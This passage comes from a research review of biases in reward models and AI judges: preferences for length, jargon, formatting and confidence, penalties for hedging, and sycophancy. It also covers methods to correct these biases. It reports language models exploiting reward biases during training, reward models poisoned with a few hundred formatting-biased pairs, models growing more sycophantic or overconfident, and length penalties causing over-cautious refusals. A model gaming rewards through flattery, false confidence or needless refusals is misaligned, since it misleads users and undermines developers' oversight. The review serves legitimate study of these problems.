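| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$, an apparent two-point penalty for opening with a vowel. The gap came from typos in the original, which GPT-4o had corrected without being asked. Comparing the two rewrites gives $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$, the correct effect. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

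The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the feature and the fixed content and one for whatever the rewriter changed by accident. This means that an accidental change adds the same reward with or without the feature. Then $\delta$ equals the true effect plus $t_1 - t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the rewards for the accidental changes in the first and second rewrites. The second assumption is that the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change whether it is adding the feature or removing it, so $t_1 - t_2$ averages out to zero.

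The assumption about accidental changes is reasonable for typos but doubtful for most of the features covered here. Adding a compliment lengthens the answer, and deleting it shortens the answer again, so the extra words don't cancel and $\delta$ includes their effect. An analyst can adjust for word count afterwards, as Isley and colleagues did in their experiment on receptive replies, but has to know which side effects to look for.

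Even so, double rewriting is a clear improvement on comparing unrelated answers. Reber and colleagues tried both methods on several leading reward models, and the plain comparison gave much larger effects for length than RATE, the double-rewriting method. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, in which longer answers also differ in other ways. For sentiment, the plain comparison erred in the other direction, giving smaller effects than RATE.

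### Where models and people part ways

A reward model that scores jargon highly is not necessarily wrong, since it is meant to predict what people like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the same rewritten pairs to models and people. They used 100 queries for each of five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a good answer has to be specific.

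GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrote them twice, following RATE. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the majority choice became the human verdict. The tests covered four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset (Skywork), and three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The rate varied widely by feature. For structure it was only about 13%, because people and reward models both chose the structured version nearly nine times out of ten. For jargon and vagueness it was over 50%. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

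GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which mostly produces padding, while longer answers on Arena often contain more content. This difference may explain why the figure for length seems at odds with Arena voters' preference for longer answers. It also supports the suspicion that part of the length coefficient in style control reflects a preference for content, and that people don't care for length itself.

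Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with the choices made by a strong reward model and by people. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. The opposite signs matter more than the sizes, because they show that the reward model clearly favoured these features while people slightly disfavoured them.

These biases probably come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. In ordinary data, an answer full of technical terms may well come from a stronger model or contain more expertise. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward the terms themselves, just as the Bradley-Terry regression attributes to length the effect of the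 thoroughness that tends to accompany it. Rewriting breaks the link between jargon and expertise, but the reward model still rewards the jargon. This explanation fits the numbers, but the researchers didn't test it by training reward models on data with and without the imbalance.

The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time and the reward models slightly less often than people. A leaderboard that relies on AI judges like these would probably give sycophantic models a larger advantage than one that relies on human votes.

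It is hard to tell exactly what the judges liked, because GPT-4o was told to make the answer more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. For the question about modern art, this could mean complimenting the user, agreeing that modern art is lazy, or both.

### Hedged answers and wrong answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, judged reward models by correct answers instead of human verdicts. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning, and used two fixed sentences in place of free rewriting. One was "The answer is" followed by an answer. The other was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" followed by the same answer. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for the added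 hedge, they propose that a sound reward model should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Most importantly, a correct answer should score higher than a wrong one, however either is phrased.

When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one direct, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper has "22.6%", but its figures for the individual models are in percentage points and average to the same number.) The first two columns of results below come from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and the last covers all four benchmarks.

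| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost through hedging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 |

Skywork-Llama-8B led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models, when the paper appeared, but on school mathematics it scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A developer who used it to pick the best of several answers would often discard a hedged correct answer in favor of a direct wrong one.

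The penalty for hedging also hardly depended on whether doubt was warranted. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it could answer, and on 98.6% of those where it had ranked a wrong answer first.

This is the cleanest evidence so far that an unmeasured feature can outweigh correctness, because the two versions differ by seven words and the benchmark records the right answer. However, it tests only one kind of hedge, which has little content. A hedge that explained what was uncertain and why might do better, as might a hedge inside a long answer.

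Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They adapted a method from Leng and colleagues (2025), who had measured how reward models scored candidate answers with numerical confidence ratings appended. Fein's team appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model would favour "high" on questions it could answer and lower labels on the others. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's own success ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, so the favoured label was a poor indicator of whether the model could answer the question.

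A test of sycophancy took questions that the reward model had got right and added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. This is compatible with the finding that reward models don't prefer sycophantic rewrites more than people do, because many of those rewrites changed the manner of an answer more than its claims. Reward models may score agreement with a factual mistake quite differently from a compliment.

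### Separate tests of confidence, warmth and authority

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence and warmth separately. It mainly examined whether reward models and AI judges can adapt to a description of a particular user, but it also recorded what six models chose without one. GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 questions about values, such as the importance of family, and rewrote them in 16 styles that combined high or low levels of verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

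Most of the models favoured verbose answers, and several favoured difficult ones. They also leaned towards cold answers over warm ones. The paper's results section mentions a preference for confident answers specifically in GPT-4.1-Mini, but its discussion says that five of the six models leaned towards verbose and assertive answers. It is safer to conclude that at least one AI judge favours confident wording and that the others may do so to varying degrees.

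The preference for cold answers is surprising given AI judges' preference for sycophantic ones. The two studies used different judges, but they also varied different things. Ghate and colleagues could compare a warm and a cold answer that took the same position, whereas a sycophantic rewrite may have moved towards the user's position. Both results make sense if judges reward agreement and ignore or even penalize a friendly tone. Nobody has yet tested this by varying agreement and warmth independently with the same judge. The experiment would be simple, since Isley and colleagues have already shown how to make a reply more receptive while keeping its verdict.

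EVALUESTEER's 165,888 comparisons all come from those 24 questions, so they are weaker evidence than you would expect from so many comparisons. Because none of the questions has a correct answer, the results can't show whether a confident tone helps a wrong answer win.

JudgeBiasBench, introduced in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), covers more features. The paper injects biases into answers under controlled conditions and concludes that they substantially affect both AI judges that write out a verdict and models that only output a score. The benchmark's superficial-quality group has seven subsets: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Assertiveness closely matches confident tone, and authority is probably the nearest to citation-like formatting.

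Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran five reward models on these seven subsets in *BIASREDUCER*. On average, the models scored the better answer higher 67.0% of the time, with a range from 57.8% to 73.9%, compared with 50% by chance. The average doesn't show how much assertiveness or authority matters by itself, or how well the models would do on the same pairs without the injected bias.

### Training on rewritten pairs

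Rewritten answers can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected the Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases mixing in a few hundred ordinary pairs. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

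| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose the sycophantic version less often than people did before the extra training.

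The design makes overcorrection likely. The answer with the added feature loses in every new pair, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature. To teach it to ignore the feature, the researchers would also have needed to add the feature to some winning answers. A penalty might be acceptable for flattery, but a reward model that learned to penalise hedging or confidence would be wrong about half the answers it scored.

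### Editing the reward model directly

Another approach leaves the training data alone and changes the calculation inside the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and in most designs computes the reward as a weighted sum, $r = w^\top h + b$. Fein and colleagues averaged $h$ over hedged answers and over direct ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ along which hedging moves $h$. They then subtracted each answer's component in that direction:

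$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Suppose a hedge moves $h$ by 2 units along $p$, and each unit lowers the reward by 1.5. The hedge then lowers the reward by 3 points. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes this penalty, and $\alpha = 0.5$ halves it.

This worked well for hedging. The average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero, with individual models between −3.6 and +1.8. The reward models also became somewhat sensitive to whether doubt was warranted. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the direct version of the correct answer 65.4% of the time when it could answer the question and 33.7% when it couldn't. But on school mathematics, two of the five reward models still preferred the direct version more often than not when they were wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

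For stated confidence, the best correction strength, $\alpha$, depended on the model. With $\alpha = 1$, the correlation between the favoured confidence label and the model's success rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. When a reward model's preference for "high" partly reflects its success, removing that preference also removes useful information. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose $\alpha$.

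The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other damage. This may be because reward models represent "agrees with the user" in much the same way as "is correct", since users are often right.

The results on length suggest that correcting a bias can produce the opposite one. The older DeBERTa model favoured long answers, as expected. Newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, favoured short ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56.2% when it was two to three times as long. Removing a length direction raised the second figure to 75.5%.

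### BiasReducer and Arena-StyleConflict

Both of these corrections require somebody to name the feature in advance. BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues, starts from a list of seven (length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy) and decides automatically which of them to correct on a new set of answers. It works in three steps:

1. Train a small network to break down the differences in $h$ between winning and losing answers into separate components, and tie one component to each feature with the help of text measurements and, for every feature except hedging, rewritten answers.
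2. For each feature, find the direction $C$ in which $h$ changes along with that component, and adjust the weights to $w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$. The strength $\lambda$ is the one that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount.
3. On a new dataset, rank the features by how closely the reward follows them and by how much each correction would change the scores, then apply the top few. This step uses no information about which answer is better.

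Adjusting $w$ is the same operation as Fein's subtraction. If $C$ has length 1, changing the weights by $\lambda$ has the same effect on the reward as subtracting the component from $h$ with $\alpha = \lambda$. The methods differ in how they find the direction, set the strength and choose the features.

Liu and colleagues report the following average accuracies for five reward models. RM-Bench-Hard contains pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style.

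| Test | Original | Further training on augmented data | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven subsets | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

Arena-StyleConflict is the only one of these tests built from real votes. Liu and colleagues searched the 140,000 conversations that Arena released in 2025 for pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, but the voter chose the shorter one. They kept 1,000 such pairs and did not rewrite the answers. The original reward models agreed with the voter in only a third of cases, so they tended to favor length and formatting even when the voter had chosen the shorter answer.

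The improvement only brings the score to 50.8%, about what random guessing would achieve, and a reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would score 100%. The test has no matching set of pairs in which the longer answer was better, so it can't distinguish a reward model that has learned to ignore length from one that has begun to penalise it. It also doesn't measure the effects of confidence, flattery or hedging, because the researchers selected the pairs by length and markdown alone.

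The gain was smaller and less consistent on JudgeBiasBench, the more relevant test for those features, and further training did better than BiasReducer for two of the five reward models. The features are also only loosely identified, since on held-out answers each component had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measurement of its feature, which means the two shared about 30% of their variation. A correction labelled "confidence" may therefore remove other things as well, or leave much of the confidence in place. Liu and colleagues also trained two other models with an edited reward model, and both were less wordy and less sycophantic than when trained with the original.

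### Side effects of rewriting and the choice of a standard

Even with double rewriting, the two answers in a pair usually differ in more than one feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example of vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". Reward models in the study strongly favoured structured answers, so the headings may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness. The human judges preferred the specific version despite its plainer layout, which makes the human result more convincing but the comparison with the reward models harder to interpret.

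Rewriters also add a feature deliberately and in large amounts. An AI judge that picks the sycophantic version 80% of the time is responding to a difference that GPT-4o was used to create. Two models on a leaderboard may differ much less in how often and how heavily they flatter. None of these studies measured how large the rewritten difference is compared with the usual difference between models' answers, so their results can't be converted into rating points.

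The human verdicts are also unreliable on individual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues score each unanimous verdict as 1 and each two-to-one verdict as two thirds, and report averages of 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. This implies that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, or slightly less if they could also declare a tie, as these participants could. The majority verdict on any one of these pairs is therefore mostly noise, and a reward model that disagrees with it 40% of the time isn't necessarily making mistakes. Comparing overall rates is more reliable. If people choose the sycophantic version half the time and AI judges choose it four times out of five, the judges are not reproducing human preferences, even if nobody can tell which individual verdicts are right.

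Agreement was much higher for vagueness, at 85.7%. But those questions required expertise, so the three judges were the researchers themselves, who had designed the vague versions and could presumably recognise them.

Even a reliable human majority can be wrong. If most people enjoyed flattery, a reward model that favored it exactly as much as they did would have a disagreement rate of zero. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers overlook more factual errors in assertive answers, so a reward model could match their verdicts perfectly and miss the same errors. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions with recorded answers, but they acknowledge that this limits them to tasks with verifiable results. Much of what people ask chat assistants, such as relationship advice or the merits of modern art, has no recorded answer to check against.

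## Training experiments in which one bias is corrected

A correction to a reward model can work on a fixed set of answers and still fail in training. During training, the language model keeps writing new answers and moves towards the kinds that score highest, including kinds that were rare in the fixed set. If a developer removes the reward for one irrelevant feature, the language model can still raise its score through other irrelevant features.

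### How training responds to a corrected reward

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. A common objective is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model's probabilities. The best possible model under this objective gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

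where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the reward model overrates one answer in a thousand by 7 points and scores all others equally. These errors would hardly affect its accuracy on a fixed test. But training multiplies the relative odds of the overrated answers by $e^7$, or about 1,100, so they would make up just over half of the trained model's output.

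The same process can turn a correction for one bias into bias substitution, in which training exploits a different bias instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a simple linear case in their proofs, which the following invented numbers illustrate. The reward is a weighted sum of length and confidence, with weights $c_L$ and $c_C$. Both features are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with correlation $\rho$. Measured in standard deviations, training then shifts their averages by

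$$\Delta_L = \frac{c_L + \rho\,c_C}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_C = \frac{c_C + \rho\,c_L}{\beta}$$

Let longer answers be less confident, with $\rho = -0.6$, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Reward | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Length corrected | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The original reward favours confident answers, but it also favours long ones, which tend to be less confident, so the two effects on confidence nearly cancel. Removing the reward for length leaves only the first effect, and the trained model is 0.6 standard deviations more confident than it would have been under the original reward. A fixed test wouldn't detect this, because it would correctly show that the weight on length is now zero and the weight on confidence hasn't changed.

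### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The chat model wrote four answers to each training prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers subtracted a length penalty from every score:

$$R' = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

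With $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 20 tokens longer than another needs 1.6 more points from the reward model to score equally well. The researchers trained four models with different random seeds at each of three settings: no penalty, $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 8$.

They then gave every model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and asked it to state the probability that its answer was right. They measured how informative these probabilities were with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

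| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

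On TriviaQA, the models trained with the strongest penalty gave far fewer right answers and were slightly more confident. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused these changes. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test MMLU would have missed them and considered the penalty a success. Sycophancy, measured by how often a model gave up a right answer when the user objected, showed no clear trend.

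Lamparth and colleagues describe the penalised models as overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy widened mainly because accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 with the strongest one. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for only 4. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four runs differed a lot.

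The strongest penalty also did more than remove a bias. Training without a penalty had lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens. The weaker penalty reversed this, and at that setting the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small for four runs to establish. The clear harm came when the penalty pushed answers well below their starting length. The experiment is therefore better evidence against penalising length heavily than against neutralising a preference for it. (Training cut every answer off at 256 tokens, which may have kept the unpenalised answers from growing further.)

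### Did the answers lose their hedges?

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty worked by discouraging hedging. Language models can write longer answers when they are unsure because they add qualifications, so a length penalty favours answers without them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and the penalty would discourage hedging further.

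This is plausible, but the researchers didn't count hedges in the trained models' answers. They also didn't test whether confidence had come to affect the reward more among those answers, though they describe a regression that could show it. The explanation also covers only part of the result, because dropping "I think" makes an answer sound surer but doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the TriviaQA test, the model gives one guess and a probability, which leaves little room for hedging. A model that states higher probabilities there may not use a more confident tone in ordinary answers.

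More frequent refusals might explain some of the lost accuracy. The researchers didn't measure refusals but consider this explanation unlikely, partly because the grader compares each answer with a reference answer. However, such a grader would presumably mark refusals as wrong, which would also lower accuracy. There is also a precedent in work that Lamparth and colleagues cite. Miao and colleagues (2025) re-tested a similar length penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model, and found that the models drifted into over-cautious refusals. They gave examples but did not check whether such refusals were more frequent than in unpenalised models. If the finding holds up, similar penalties made one model too bold and others too cautious, so it would be hard to predict which feature a length penalty will affect.

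### Why a fixed test can't tell removal from relocation

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a correction by comparing two language models trained from the same starting point, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The classification depends on how the models differ in true quality and on whether any irrelevant feature other than the corrected one has changed.

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
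|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The length penalty at $\lambda = 8$ counts as harmful bias substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is taken as the measure of true quality and stated confidence is assumed not to affect quality. Corrections belong to a separate category if their outcome depends on the data used to fit them, such as votes by people or AI judges.

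Their main theorem says that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. This holds however many features the test covers, and even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The linear case shows why. With $\beta = 1$ and a weight of 1 on length, removing that weight changes every other feature by minus its correlation with length in the starting model's answers. Here are four invented starting models:

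| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| B | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Four developers with different starting models could apply the same correction to the same reward model and get identical scores on the same test, because the test doesn't involve the starting model. Their trained models would still differ in all the ways the table lists.

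The theorem means that a good test score can't guarantee a good outcome, but the score may still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard test predicted the results of optimising against those models fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when it was used to train a language model.

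A second theorem shows that measuring the trained models' own answers can distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions and requires a measure of true quality and a complete list of irrelevant features. The paper acknowledges that, in practice, a developer can rule out substitution only among the features they measured. It recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and trying each correction on at least two starting models from different families.

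Arena's visitors vote on the new models' own answers, so it is not a fixed test in this sense. But its rankings don't show which features changed from one model to the next. Because style control corrects for length but not for confidence or flattery, it could encourage bias substitution among developers who tune their models for the leaderboard, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Other published corrections

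Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two existing length corrections to see whether they still work when somebody optimises against them. Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction from the reward model's internal representations. Huang and colleagues' (2025) method fits a curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction from each score. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to every prompt and selected the one that each of five reward models scored highest, which is a milder form of optimisation than training.

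Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones a reward model has to choose between, the correlation became slightly stronger. For three of the five reward models, this same-prompt correlation also changed from positive to negative, so shorter answers tended to get higher rewards.

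| Average over five reward models | No correction | Huang's curve | Fein's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of length correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Size of length correlation within prompts, school mathematics | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of chosen answers, school mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The consequences were mostly small. With Huang's curve, the AlpacaEval answers chosen by two reward models lost slightly more often than they won against the uncorrected choices, while those chosen by two others did slightly better. The largest drop in mathematics was 3.6 percentage points. Fein's method improved the AlpacaEval choices of four reward models and made those of the fifth worse, with a win rate of 46.2%. Lamparth and Fein are authors of both papers, and they ran Huang's curve at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model,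 so an independent comparison would be useful. Length was the only irrelevant feature they measured, so the failures could be either substitution or overcorrection.

The paper's survey of 30 published corrections found the same gap in the evidence. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test just described. Another twelve reported that quality rose in the trained or selected answers but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the effect on quality. None measured the confidence of the trained model's answers. The published results therefore can't establish whether the corrections succeeded.

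In one of the five, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested an older method that balances the training data so that long answers are preferred less often. A GPT-4o judge preferred the uncorrected model's answers 45% of the time and the corrected model's 25%. The correction cut the average answer from the starting model's 198 tokens to 125. The strongest penalty on Llama had also pushed length well below its starting point.

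### Shorter answers and sycophancy

A length correction might affect how often a model takes the user's side, as well as how confident it sounds. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). This makes sense, because telling somebody they behaved badly usually takes some explaining. A developer who rewards brevity might therefore also reward taking the user's side.

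The link between length and sycophancy depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the researchers used each model's separate one-word verdict on the same conflict, they found no reliable association with length, and the two measures agreed on only 72.1% of answers. The length penalty on Llama also did not clearly change how often the model gave in to an objection. The paper cites Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found the opposite relationship, in which a language model trained to exploit a reward model's preference for wordy answers also became more sycophantic. Correcting for length could therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the models and the kind of sycophancy.

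### Training models to be warm

Changing a model's manner can affect its accuracy even without a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies.

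The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human annotations. They also added statements to the questions to see how the warm models would respond to a user's feelings or mistaken beliefs.

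| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong answer that the user believed | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The average for plain questions is lower, so the range presumably refers to particular models and conditions. The rows come from different regressions, so small differences between them mean little.

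Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. Four of the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, while Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced their extra errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The most informative control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The three models trained on these had error rates ranging from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Their error rates were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions. The share was around 90% in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), where this control did not include GPT-4o, so the contrast was probably weaker for GPT-4o.

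Training on rewritten replies in general therefore doesn't explain the errors. But the "warm" style in this study included empathy, informal wording and validating language, so the models may have learned to validate users as well as to sound friendly. Isley and colleagues' experiment showed that a reply can become more considerate without changing its verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, which would help separate friendliness from validation, but they didn't try it. Agreement with the user can't explain all the errors, because the warm models also made more mistakes on questions where the user had expressed no view.

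If leaderboard voters like the warm model's friendly manner and don't notice its extra mistakes, it gains votes. Length control would then raise its score further, because its answers are shorter than its rivals'.

### How little biased data is enough

Ibrahim and colleagues changed every reply in their training data, but a reward model can acquire a strong bias from far fewer examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed the examples containing bold text or lists from a dataset of about 71,600 preference pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs.

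| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original dataset, about 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and about 500 were enough to create a strong preference for bold. These pairs were unusually effective because the answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. A reward model would probably need more ordinary votes to learn the same preference, because in those the formatted answer also differs in content and sometimes loses.

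Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with the biased reward models, either on one fixed batch of answers or by repeatedly collecting and scoring the model's newest answers. The repeated method increased bold text and lists considerably more. After its first round, with 20,000 training pairs, it had produced about as much bias as the fixed batch did with 60,000, and the bias kept growing in later rounds. This is direct evidence that a model exploits a reward more fully when training keeps scoring its newest answers.

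Training data might just as easily teach a preference for features outside style control, such as compliments or references, but the training experiments didn't cover those. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge preferred an answer with a link to the same answer without one 87% of the time. The figure varied widely among six other preference models, from 27% to 85%.

The same test includes what looks like bias substitution inside a reward model. OffsetBias is the reward model FsfairX, retrained to correct several biases other than formatting. FsfairX chose the version with a list 68.5% of the time, and OffsetBias chose it 84% of the time. The preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, so the retraining didn't strengthen every formatting bias. The new training data may simply have had more lists among the winning answers.

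Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. Deleting every pair with bold or lists discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model noticeably less accurate. When the reward model learned separate scores for quality and formatting, its preference for the formatted version fell from around 90% to between 50% and 53%, with little change in accuracy. But the evaluation used fixed test pairs and answers from existing models, so it can't show what a language model trained on the corrected reward would do instead.

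### Approval without correctness

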